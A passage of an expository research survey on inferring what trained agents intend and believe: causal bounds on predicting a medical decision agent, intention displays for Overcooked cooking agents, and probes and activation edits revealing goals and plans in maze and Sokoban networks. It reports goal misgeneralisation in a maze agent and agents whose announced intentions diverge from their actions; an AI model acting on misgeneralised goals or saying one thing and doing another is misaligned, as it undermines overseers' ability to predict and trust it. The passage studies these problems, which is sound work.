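The observer can learn more if the hospital also supplies figures about the new patients. In the paper's example, developers trained the agent mostly on young patients, 40 per cent of whom had a Z of 1. The new patients are older, and 90 per cent of them have a Z of 1. Nobody knows why the figure is higher, so the observer learns less about the agent than she would if a drug simply fixed Z. If the figure were 100 per cent, the bounds would be the same as for the drug. For this kind of change, the bounds aren't always as tight as possible, so an agent may be predictable even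 when the bounds don't show it.

Training in several environments also helps. Suppose a new programme fixes both blood pressure and diet, and 30 per cent of the original patients already had both at the new values. The observer then has no relevant outcomes for the other 70 per cent. If the agent also trained in a clinic that fixed everyone's diet at the new value, and 60 per cent of patients there had the new blood pressure, the observer lacks outcomes for only 40 per cent. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds from several such environments are at least as tight as those from the original one alone.

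For the third row, they let the agent's probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between distributions. They estimated the bounds by random sampling, so the true minimum may be slightly lower. An agent might also fail to distinguish treatments that it expects to work almost equally well. If it reliably picks the better one only when the gap is more than 0.1, the observer has to show that the gap exceeds 0.1 rather than zero.

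In the fourth row, the observer is partly unsure of the agent's goal. The agent pursues its own measure of health, and the observer knows only that when Y is 1, the agent's measure is also 1 at least 90 per cent of the time. The resulting formula never gives a positive number, so this assumption alone can't rule out a treatment. The observer would also need to know how often the agent's measure is 1 for patients whose Y is 0.

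Knowledge about causes can be more useful. If the observer knew that no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, she could apply the success rates among patients whose Z was already 1 to all patients, and the gap in favour of treatment 1 would be exactly 0.5. The agent would also have to believe that there was no such factor, so someone might need to tell it. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds tighten even if this assumption holds only among patients who are alike in some recorded respect.

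The bounds also allow for every model that fits the record, however strange. A doctor might find model B far-fetched, since it implies that the drug makes treatment 0 work for every patient of types 2, 3 and 5. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that their results aren't probabilistic, and that this may be a limitation. They also warn that the bounds may be unreliable where there is feedback, for example if each treatment changed the measurements the agent used to choose the next one.

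### Whether the agent thinks it is being fair

A hospital might also want to know whether the agent believes that its decisions are fair. Bellot and colleagues adapt a definition that compares a person's actual prospects with those she would have had if she had belonged to a different group. They say that the agent "intends" to be fair if its world model predicts the same prospects in both cases, for any decision and any kind of patient. This uses "intends" loosely, because an agent could believe that its decisions were fair without caring whether they were, and the definition does not require commitment in Bratman's sense.

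Even so, behaviour can't establish that the agent intends to be fair. Suppose 70 per cent of the women who receive a certain treatment do well. The agent might believe that none of these women would have done well if they had been men, or that all of them would have. It could therefore believe that being male would have changed their success rate by anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Bellot and colleagues prove that this range always has a width of 1 and always includes zero. The observer can therefore never show that the agent believes a decision is unfair, or that it believes the decision is close to fair.

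The record doesn't show how a woman would have fared if she had been a man, so the agent's model could include any answer to that question without contradicting what happened. Bellot and colleagues also consider direct discrimination, which compares the effects of setting the group to each value while holding everything else fixed. The record can narrow the range of possible values for this measure, but the range always includes zero.

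Similarly, they define a treatment as harming a patient if she would have done better on some default treatment. They say in their introduction that an observer provably can't infer an agent's view of harm, but their theorem is weaker and gives a range. In training, treatment 0 works for 40 per cent of patients and treatment 1 for 60 per cent. If an observer knows only these rates, the agent might believe that treatment 1 helps everyone whom treatment 0 would have helped, plus another 20 per cent, and harms nobody. Or it might believe that treatment 1 fails all of the 40 per cent whom treatment 0 would have helped. Models A and B both put the harm at 20 per cent, because only patients of type 3 do worse on treatment 1.

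### What an adaptable agent must have learned

An earlier theorem by two of the same researchers seems to give the observer more hope. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment if, without further training, it has low regret across a large enough set of changes to that environment. Regret is how far the agent's expected result falls short of the best possible.

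In one example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment she didn't give them. She can't experiment on them by making random choices. To make good decisions straight away, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause their symptoms. A medical AI that could do the same would need similar knowledge.

Richens and Everitt use "learned" to mean that the agent's policy contains the same information as the causal model, so someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices alone. Unlike the explicit goal in an autopilot, the model doesn't have to be a separate, readable part of the network.

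The treatment example shows roughly how the reconstruction works. Suppose the agent knows that each patient has received the second drug with probability p, but not which patients have received it. Without the drug, the gap in favour of treatment 1 is 0.2. With it, the gap is 0.6 under model A, so an agent with that model would choose treatment 1 whatever the value of p. Under model B the gap with the drug is −0.4, so the overall gap is

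0.2 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × p = 0.2 − 0.6p

An agent with model B would therefore switch to treatment 0 when p passed one third. An observer who saw it switch there could infer that it believed the gap with the drug to be −0.4. Richens and Everitt's proof applies this idea to whole networks of causes by searching for the mixtures of changes at which the agent's best decision switches.

If the agent is always optimal, the reconstruction is exact for almost all environments. If the agent has a little regret, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the reconstruction may miss some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden variables, and measured how the method's accuracy depended on the agent's regret.

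The theorem applies only if the agent does well under changes to every variable in the environment, including hidden ones. It also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't alter the parts of the environment that determine its success. Labelling a scan would qualify, but most control tasks would not, because each action changes the situation. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

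### Testing an agent before deployment

The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the agent. Bellot and colleagues assume that it is right about its training environment, while Richens and Everitt assume that it does well under a wide range of changes. An agent with model B meets the first condition perfectly but fails the second when the new drug arrives. So a hospital can't take a flawless record in one place as a sign that the agent understands what causes what.

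The hospital could learn more by testing the agent under different conditions, starting with those most likely to change when the agent goes into use. If the agent chose well under all of them, the hospital would have good reason to think that the agent's world model was right in the respects that mattered. Anyone who knew the true effects of the treatments could then predict the agent's choices fairly easily, by working out the best choice and expecting the agent to make it.

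But no hospital could test every change. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) sets the same standard, calling an agent "robustly capable" only if its policy is optimal under every shift. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. For any condition it hadn't tested, the hospital would have to ask, as Bellot and colleagues do, how much of the existing evidence still applied.

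Some of these tests can be done without treating anyone. To distinguish model A from model B, the hospital needs to know only which treatment the agent would choose for patients on the second drug. If the agent can take a description of the drug as an input, the hospital can give it that description and record its choice. This would reveal what the agent believed, though not whether the belief was true, and it would work only if the agent chose as it would for a real patient. Bellot and colleagues raise the same doubt about asking a language model what it would do, since its answer may not match its later behaviour. Researchers can also try to decode an agent's beliefs from its internal activations, without relying on what the agent reports.

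## Three displays of a trained agent's intentions in the Overcooked game

The hospital can test its agent before anyone relies on it, but someone who works beside an agent also has to predict what it will do from one second to the next. Researchers often use Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, to study how a display could help. In the version they use, two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid and try to serve as many onion soups as they can in a fixed time. A person or a trained network can control either cook.

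A soup takes three onions. The cooks put them in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it with a dish and carry it to a serving area, which earns the team 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. Interacting can mean picking up an onion, dropping it in a pot or serving a soup, depending on where the cook is and what it is holding. Two cooks can't occupy the same square, so they easily get in each other's way.

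A typical trained agent outputs one of these six actions at each step and nothing else. When it sets off with an onion, its partner can't tell whether it is heading for the near pot, the far pot, or a counter where the partner is supposed to pick the onion up. Three research groups have tried to answer such questions with displays, one based on recorded games, one on a second network that predicts the agent's behavior, and one on an intermediate choice that the agent's own network makes.

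### Desires written down by an observer

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (*Intention-aware policy graphs*, 2024) assume that an observer can watch an agent but can't inspect its network or its reward. They recorded 1,500 games of up to 400 steps and described each moment with a short list of facts, such as what the agent was holding, whether each pot was empty or cooking, and which move would bring the agent closer to the nearest onion. Moments with the same description count as one state. They then counted how often each action and next state followed each state. The result is a policy graph, in which arrows join the states and each arrow has a probability.

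The graph contains no goals, so the observer has to propose some. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call these proposals desires and treat them as hypotheses. Each desire consists of a set of states and an action that would fulfil the desire in those states. They proposed three for Overcooked: serving a soup, putting an onion in an empty pot, and adding an onion to a pot that already has one.

An agent's intention to fulfil a desire d from a state s is then the probability that it will go on to do so:

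I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path)

Here a_d is the action that fulfils the desire. The sum covers every path from s to a state where the agent could take that action, except paths on which it has already fulfilled the desire.

Suppose that an agent holding an onion reaches the pot with probability 0.7 and a counter with probability 0.3. At the pot it puts the onion in with probability 0.9, and otherwise the game ends. From the counter it returns to where it started, still holding the onion, with probability 0.5, and otherwise the game ends. If H is the intention to cook at the start and K is the intention at the counter, then

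H = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × K

K = 0.5 × H

Substituting the second line into the first gives H = 0.63 + 0.15H, so H is 0.63 / 0.85, or 0.74, and K is 0.37. The published algorithm reaches the same answer by working backwards from the pot. The direct route contributes 0.63, a route with one detour to the counter contributes about 0.09, and a route with two contributes about 0.01. The algorithm usually stops when the contribution falls below 0.0001, which happens here by the fifth detour.

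### A threshold that the observer sets

A partner glancing at a screen can't do much with a list of probabilities, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add a commitment threshold, the lowest probability at which the observer says that the agent intends something. With a threshold of 0.5, the display in the example would show an intention to cook at the start and at the pot, where the probability is 0.9, but nothing at the counter. With a threshold of 0.3, it would show the intention in all three places.

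The choice of threshold is a trade-off between the share of time the display shows an intention, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call "interpretability", and the average probability that the agent fulfils it, which they call "reliability". In the example, the display always shows an intention at the lower threshold, and the average probability is 0.74. The higher threshold raises the average to 0.81 but leaves the display blank 15 per cent of the time.

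An observer can lower the threshold and give the agent more "commitments" without changing the agent, so this is not commitment in Bratman's sense. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) comes closer with a definition that applies to a whole sequence of states. It counts an agent as committed to a goal if, from some step onwards, a measure of its intention stays above a threshold whenever the goal is still feasible and not yet achieved. This definition requires persistence, but it doesn't require the agent to have settled on anything.

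The probability in a policy graph also has no time limit, so an agent that wanders for 300 steps before dropping its onion in the pot counts as fulfilling its intention just as much as one that walks straight there. A partner deciding whether to fetch a dish needs to know which to expect.

The graph can supply some of that detail, because an observer can ask how the agent will fulfil an intention as well as what the intention is. In one state from the experiments, an agent stands with a dish at a pot of finished soup, and the graph gives an intention of 0.82 to serve. If an observer asks how the agent will fulfil this intention, the program returns the most promising path: interact to collect the soup, go right, go down, and interact to serve. If an observer asks why the agent would take an action, the program calculates whether it is expected to raise the probability of fulfilling an intention.

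### How reliable the reported intentions were

The best results came from a kitchen called Random 0, where a counter separates the cooks. One cook has to pass onions and dishes across it to the other, who has the pots and the serving area. With a threshold of 0.5, the graph attributed an intention to the trained agent on the pot side 77 per cent of the time, with a 91 per cent probability of fulfilment. In a cramped kitchen with a single pot, the agents that specialised in delivering soup were also very likely to fulfil the intentions attributed to them, but the graph attributed one only 15 per cent of the time, and they appeared idle for most of the game.

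The 91 per cent is an average of the graph's own probabilities, calculated from the games that the researchers used to build it, so it is not a success rate in new games. It must also be above 50 per cent if the display reports only intentions with probabilities above 0.5. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues included an agent that chose every move at random, and it too appeared highly reliable. In a few states, which came up less than 0.1 per cent of the time in the cramped kitchen, random moves were likely to fulfil a desire eventually. The measure that MacDermott and colleagues applied to the mouse would give this agent zero, because it counts only how much better than chance a goal predicts an agent's moves.

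In the same study, the researchers also built copies of their agents that chose moves using only the policy graph. In Random 0, one agent and its partner averaged 108 points. When a copy based on the simplest description of the kitchen replaced the agent, the average fell to zero, so the pair served nothing. Adding the direction of the partner to the description restored the score. Yet the agent's intention measures were almost the same whichever description the researchers used. A policy graph can therefore produce respectable intention measures while leaving out information the agent needs to play.

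A better test would be to play new games, collect every moment when the display shows an intention of 0.74, and check whether the agent fulfils it about 74 per cent of the time. If the agent did so only half the time, the display would be overstating how likely the agent is to follow through, which is what matters to a partner.

### Agents that fitted no proposed desire

Some agents never acted on any of the three desires. In a kitchen called Unident_s, where each cook has a separate area with its own access to what it needs, one agent had trained with a partner that imitated human players. The pair averaged 102 points, but the partner had done all the work. The trained agent never reached a state where it could have fulfilled a desire, and the researchers concluded that it was behaving randomly and had not trained properly. The lack of an intention on the display would have reflected the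 agent's behaviour more accurately than the score, which suggested that the pair was cooperating.

The cooks on the supply side of Random 0 also had no reported intentions. In their case, this was because they couldn't reach a pot or the serving area, so they couldn't fulfil any desire on the list. They were still useful, passing onions and dishes across the counter. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest adding desires for putting an onion or a plate on the counter.

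An operator who sees only a blank display can't tell which of these cases applies. To investigate, the method has a person look through stretches of play with no reported intention and propose new desires. The researchers prefer this to having a program discover desires from statistics, because the program could pick up accidental regularities and would leave the observer to work out why anyone would have the desires it found.

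*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 830 recorded drives, again with desires written by hand. The map data did not include the colours of traffic lights, so the researchers treated every light as red. A car that correctly drives through a green light then looks as though it has failed to act on a desire to stop. The observer's choice of facts can make a display wrong even when the list of desires is sensible.

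### A partner who stops passing plates

A policy graph combines the agent's habits with the behaviour of everything around it, including its partner. In the onion example, suppose a new partner often stands in front of the pot, so the agent reaches it only 40 per cent of the time and ends up at the counter the other 60 per cent. The intention to cook falls from 0.74 to 0.51, although the agent's network has not changed. A display based on the old games would still show 0.74.

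One recorded game in Random 0 shows how this can happen even with a familiar partner. Between about steps 200 and 280, the graph attributed no intention to the agent on the pot side. Both pots were full of soup and the agent needed a plate, but its partner kept putting onions on the counter instead. After step 300 the agent was holding soup next to the serving area, so the intention to serve should have been easy to fulfil, but it turned back and forth and tried to interact with an onion on the counter.

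The agent had reached a state that hadn't occurred in the games used to build the graph, so the graph had no probabilities for it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear of onions so that its partner could pass plates over it, and that it had never encountered an onion there while holding soup. An observer could estimate an intention from the most similar known state, but here that might have been one where the agent went on to serve.

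The study doesn't show what would happen in a new kitchen, because the researchers trained a new agent for each kitchen and built a separate graph for it. Many facts in the graph are relative, such as which way to go for the nearest pot, so an observer could apply an old graph to a new floor plan. But the probabilities would still come from the old kitchen, which raises the same problem as treating new patients based on an old record.

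### Arrows for the next three moves

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, train a second network to predict the agent's next three actions and draw them on the kitchen floor as arrows and icons. They propose no desires, but if the arrows point right, right and up towards a pot, the human player can guess that the agent is taking its onion there. The predictor's input comes only from the game, so it works without access to the agent's network.

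To train the network, the researchers recorded 496,000 steps of the agent playing with copies of itself and with other agents of three skill levels. The network takes in the last ten steps of the game and gives a probability for each possible action at the current step and each of the next two. It predicts the three actions separately, which is simpler than predicting whole sequences.

They tested this with two kinds of agent. One had trained by self-play, that is, with copies of itself. Such agents play well but tend to ignore what their partner is doing. The other had trained by fictitious co-play, with a varied group of partners at different skill levels, and was more cooperative. In one of the paper's examples, both agents want to reach the serving area and a person is standing on one of the two routes. The co-play agent takes the other route, while the self-play agent heads straight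 for the person.

Of the 87 participants, one group saw no predictions, another saw random arrows, and a third saw the trained network's predictions. Each person played ten 80-second games, one with each agent in each of five kitchens. The random arrows let the researchers check whether any benefit came from the content of the predictions rather than from having something extra on the screen. Nobody in that group knew the arrows were random.

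The trained predictor helped with both agents, even though the co-play agent was already a much better partner. It significantly improved scores in four of the five kitchens. The exception was Clear Division, a large kitchen where most teams quickly settled on one player filling the pots and the other serving. Their paths hardly crossed, so there was little for the arrows to improve.

In the four kitchens where scores rose, people with the trained predictor also said they could better predict what the agent intended. Random arrows gave no such benefit, and people were less satisfied with them than with the trained predictions. People with the trained predictor did not rate the cooperation as significantly more efficient than people with no predictor did, although it was more efficient. The comparisons of ratings treat several games by the same person as independent, which makes the results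 look somewhat more certain than they are.

### Predictions for human partners

What makes an arrow false is simple: the agent does something else. At five steps a second, three actions take 0.6 seconds, so a player finds out almost at once. Wang and colleagues measured how often the predicted actions were correct, first in recorded games with other trained agents and then in the games with people:

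| Kitchen | Self-play agent, trained partners | Self-play agent, people | Co-play agent, trained partners | Co-play agent, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 79% | 82% | 90% | 87% |
| Double Rings | 71% | 62% | 88% | 78% |
| Double Counters | 74% | 66% | 85% | 77% |
| Matrix | 76% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| Clear Division | 73% | 78% | 91% | 83% |

Accuracy was lower with people in seven of the ten comparisons, though the paper's text gives the number as eight. Wang and colleagues think people's behaviour varies more than trained agents' and creates situations that were not in the training data. Accuracy fell most for the self-play agent in Matrix, a complicated kitchen with several reasonable ways to divide the work. If each arrow there were right 60 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all three would be right 22 per cent of the time. The errors probably cluster,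 so the true figure is probably higher.

The display can also affect whether its predictions come true. A player who sees that the agent is about to go left may step aside, making that move easier, or may misread the arrows and block it. The agent's next observation then depends on how the player reacted to the arrows, but the predictor learned from games in which nobody could see them.

The recorded games and the games with people took place in the same five kitchens, so the study tests new partners but not new kitchens. In a new kitchen, the agent might behave strangely, and the predictor might fail to anticipate what it does. These would be separate failures, because a predictor could in principle be right about an agent that was playing badly, and a partner would want it to be.

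Viewers also have to infer the agent's goal from the arrows. Someone who sees the agent approaching a pot with an onion will probably guess correctly why it is going there, but someone who sees three arrows in the middle of a long corridor can tell little about what the agent will do at the end. Wang and colleagues suggest that a later version could name the agent's current goal. They would then need to define what counts as a goal, a problem that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues handled by writing desires by hand.

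### A manager and a worker

The third display uses an agent that already chooses among named goals. In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) divided an Overcooked agent into two networks, a manager and a worker. The manager selects one of twelve subtasks, such as "pick up onion from dispenser" or "serve soup". The worker receives this subtask and a map of the places where the agent could complete it, then chooses the move. The researchers picked the subtasks because people divide up the game similarly.

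The selected subtask is close to an explicit goal, since the worker uses it to choose every move. A display can name the subtask without an observer to propose desires or a second network to make predictions. However, one of the twelve options is "unknown", and the worker's map is blank when the manager selects it.

The manager also selects a subtask again at every step, so it can switch at any time. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues could have made it keep each subtask for longer, but they found that more frequent selection made training more efficient and gave better results for the computing time they had.

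Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, turned the manager's selections into announcements. ("XAI" means explainable AI.) They used the original workers but trained their own manager for a single kitchen with a long counter in the middle. In a trial with eight students, announcements at every step proved overwhelming because the manager often switched subtasks even when the agent seemed to be working steadily on one.

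They therefore limited the announcements to moments when a partner might need them. The agent announces a subtask when the person is in its way, when the subtask is essential to the next soup, when it has travelled some distance since the last announcement, or when the manager has switched to something new. At least six seconds must pass between announcements. The announcements follow templates such as "Now I'll [subtask]" and "Excuse me, I want to [subtask]".

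### Scores and feelings about the agent

After excluding people who had technical trouble or failed attention checks, Fernandes and Sardinha had 38 participants. Fourteen played without announcements, fourteen saw them as text at the bottom of the screen, and ten heard the same words from a synthetic voice. Each person played four 80-second games.

The announcements did not significantly improve scores. People averaged 114 points with them and 125 without. If the announcements had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 14 per cent of the time. The difference was about 0.5 standard deviations, which the study was too small to detect reliably. It had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.86 standard deviations or more. Fernandes and Sardinha therefore describe the work as exploratory.

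People who received announcements improved faster, by 9.3 points a game compared with 4.6, but this difference was not significant either. If the average scores cover all four games, a linear trend would take people with announcements from about 100 points to 128, and people without them from about 118 to 132. Much of the faster improvement may therefore have been catching up from a lower starting score. The participants also rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average, so they may have had little need to be told what the agent was doing. People who rarely play games might respond differently.

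The groups differed most clearly in how strong a working bond they felt with the agent. On a seven-point scale, the average was 3.23 for people who heard announcements, 4.26 for those who saw text, and 4.65 for those who got no announcements. One participant in the last group wrote, "I think we became friends." Fernandes and Sardinha compared the groups on 13 such scales, which increases the risk of a chance finding, but the difference in working bond remained significant after they corrected for this.

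Even these results call for caution. The audio group had only ten people, and the voice came from each person's web browser, so some may have disliked the agent simply because it sounded unpleasant. Several people in the text group didn't notice the messages until late in the experiment, so text may have done less harm only because fewer people read it.

### A true report heard as a promise

Fernandes and Sardinha propose a different explanation, which one participant in the text group described well. In the last two games, this participant noticed that the agent said it "was going to do A and then did B or C", and began to pay attention to what the agent was actually going to do instead of what it announced.

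The announcement may have been accurate. Suppose the manager selects "place onion in pot" and the display shows, "I'll put the onion in the pot." This is true at that step, because the worker is using that subtask to choose a move. At the next step, the person has moved, and the manager selects again from a new observation, without giving its earlier selection any special weight. If it now selects "pick up dish from dispenser", the agent will turn round.

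A small chance of switching subtasks at each step adds up quickly. If the manager kept its current subtask with probability 0.95 at each step, and carrying an onion to the pot took 20 steps, the agent would get there without a switch only 36 per cent of the time. The game ran at ten steps a second, so the trip would take two seconds. Announcements are at least six seconds apart, and the manager makes about 60 selections in that time. Each text message stays on the screen for four seconds, or 40 selections, and the rule against frequent announcements may prevent the agent from correcting it.

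People who announce an intention do more than report a current inclination. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) notes that people are under social pressure to keep to intentions they have announced. A cook who hears "I'll get the onion" stops considering whether to get it herself. She may fetch a dish instead, and lose time if the onion never arrives. The agent's future-tense templates give her reason to rely on the agent in this way, whereas "heading for the onions" would claim less.

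The agent was equally likely to change course in all three groups. Without announcements, a player who saw it change direction could put this down to good judgement. Fernandes and Sardinha think that the voice made the inconsistency much harder to overlook, and that people felt let down by a partner that kept abandoning what it had said it would do. This explanation fits the ratings, but the study didn't test it directly. Researchers could count how often the agent abandoned an announced subtask in each game and check whether the bond was weakest in the games where this happened most. They could also test the same voice with an agent that sticks to the subtasks it announces.

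### New partners and kitchens for the announcing agent

An announcement can be false as a report, if the manager had selected a different subtask at that moment, or as a prediction, if the agent doesn't carry out the subtask. Engineers could check the report against the program's records. The bond ratings suggest that people judge the announcement as a prediction.

With a new partner, the report stays true because the display takes it straight from the manager. Its value as a prediction may change a great deal, though, since a partner who moves unexpectedly can make the manager switch subtasks more often. Fernandes and Sardinha trained their manager with a copy of itself as the partner and gave it the partner's current subtask as an input. A human player doesn't choose from a list of twelve subtasks and may not have settled on one.

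Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report that the original agent scored more than ten times as high as its rivals in altered kitchens, which suggests that the rivals scored very little there. With unfamiliar agents and with people, it scored more than 18 per cent higher. But these results measure only how well the agent cooks, and they come from managers trained on five kitchens rather than one. An agent could do well in an altered kitchen while switching subtasks more often than before, which would make its announcements a worse guide to its actions than its score would suggest.

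Some participants wanted the agent to understand them as well. One complained that it could only guess what the player wanted, and that there was no way to tell it to act differently. Another wanted it to notice a mistake and tell the player to get out of the way. The manager has no model of what its partner is trying to do, and treats the person's position much like any other feature of the kitchen.

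Other agents do predict their partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) uses the state an Overcooked agent expects after its own action to infer where the agent thinks its partner will go. Displaying this prediction would let players see when the agent had misunderstood them, though it still wouldn't commit the agent to anything.

### When the partner gets to the pot first

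Fernandes and Sardinha suggest giving the manager a "commitment horizon" longer than a single step, so that an announced subtask lasts. But a good teammate also changes course when its subtask is no longer needed, for example if it is carrying an onion to a pot that needs one more and its human partner adds one first.

The three displays would respond differently to the pot becoming full. In a policy graph, the description of the kitchen changes, and the intention to add an onion to that pot drops at once, provided that the recorded games included a similar situation. The arrows should turn when the predictor forecasts that the agent will turn, and should keep pointing to the full pot if the agent is about to carry on to it. The text announcement could stay on the screen for up to four seconds after the manager had selected something else.

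Suppose the pot still needs its onion, but someone leaves a dish within easy reach of the agent. An agent that had settled on delivering the onion would walk past the dish. A manager that chooses again at every step might have the worker drop the onion on a counter, pick up the dish, and return for the onion after dealing with the dish.

Researchers could stage both situations from the same starting point. If an agent delivered the onion despite the dish but gave up when the pot was full, the researchers would have some grounds for saying that it intended to fill the pot, whichever display they used. A manager that had to keep each subtask for 20 steps could pass the first part of this test because it wasn't allowed to switch. It would fail the second part by carrying its onion to a full pot, unless it also checked at each step whether the subtask was still possible. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues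 already include such a check by letting their manager select only subtasks that are possible at that moment.

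## Plans decoded from inside networks that play Sokoban and cross grids

The Overcooked agent could announce a subtask because its designers had given it a list of twelve. Most trained networks have no such list, but training may still produce something inside them that works as a goal or a plan, which an engineer might be able to find and display. Researchers have looked inside a network that crosses mazes, networks that push boxes around a puzzle board, and a language model that moves through a grid described in text.

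### Reading activations and editing them

When a network processes an observation, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which later layers use. Anyone who runs the network can record these numbers, but it is hard to know what they stand for. A probe learns to translate them. To train one, researchers run the network many times, record its activations g, and label each recording with the fact they want to read, such as the direction in which the agent moves next. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns a list of weights w_k for each possible answer k and scores that answer as

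score(k) = w_k · g

The dot means the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The probe's reading is the answer with the highest score.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. For example, a network that drives a car might carry the colour of the car in front from layer to layer because the camera picture includes it. A probe could read the colour even if it never affected the steering. A powerful probe might also compute the answer itself. To guard against this, researchers keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the raw observation. If the probes trained on the raw observation do just as well, the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the network.

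To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers edit the activations while the network is running so that the probe gives a different reading, then see what the agent does. This is called an intervention. If changing the reading from "left" to "right" makes the agent turn right, then whatever the probe reads helps to control the agent.

### Cheese outside its usual corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did this with a maze network that Langosco and colleagues had trained as an example of goal misgeneralisation. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

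The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted whether it would do so with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The agent was more likely to reach cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps to it. They concluded that the network pursues at least two goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

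About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 whose activations were high where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones recorded in another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mostly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

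The researchers could also create a target by hand. When they set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability, per step, that the agent would take the direct route to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find. The agent was hardest to steer to squares far from the route to the top right corner.

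They also recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this change made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it a second time did not make the agent more likely to. A similar edit for the corner attracted the agent there when added, but did not keep it away when subtracted. Each edit worked in only one direction, so neither simply raises or lowers how much the agent wants something.

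An engineer could use the cheese channels to display where the cheese is, but those channels alone would not show whether the agent is going there. The agent sometimes ignored the cheese, and it sometimes ignored the activation that the researchers had set by hand. To know where the agent is going, the engineer would also have to read whatever determines whether it goes to the cheese or the corner.

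### Arrows on a Sokoban board

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and good play requires planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network that had learned the game by trial and error. Its designers gave it neither a model of how boxes move nor a procedure for planning. Before each move, the network runs its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. Each layer has a memory that holds 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 board.

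The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. They labelled each square with what the agent went on to do there in recorded games. Probes that read one square's 32 numbers have only 160 weights each, but they did far better than probes trained on the picture of the board. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares barely improved them, which suggests that the network stores its plans for a square at that square.

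Bush and colleagues drew the readings as arrows on the board. The arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets, though often with a flaw such as a missing arrow. By redrawing the arrows after each tick, the researchers could watch a plan form. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In one level, the arrows first showed a short route that was blocked, and then a longer one that worked. In another, a box's route switched to a different target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks, the arrows predicted its later moves better as the ticks went by.

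To test whether the arrows guide the agent, they built levels with a short route and a long one. Normally the agent takes the short route. To change a square's reading to answer k, they added the probe's own weights for that answer to the activations:

g′ = g + w_k

In 200 levels of each of two types, they wrote "never" on squares along the short route and an arrow towards the long one, and counted a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Edits to the agent's own path succeeded 90 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, and edits to a box's path succeeded 56 to 81 per cent of the time. Random edits of similar size succeeded about 30 per cent of the time in most layers. This makes the 56 per cent, which came from the first layer, less impressive, but the higher rates are strong evidence that the network uses what the probes read.

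### Weaker control in harder levels

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and used similar probes, but tested them on difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. Their edits changed the activations only as much as was needed to bring a reading up to a chosen strength. They also trained probes to read which box the agent would move next and which target it would fill next:

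| What the probe reads | Accuracy (F1) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a probe misses cases or raises false alarms. For the best-case column, the researchers tried every alternative and counted a success if any worked. For boxes, they did this because many edits failed when they would have pushed a box where it would obviously get stuck.

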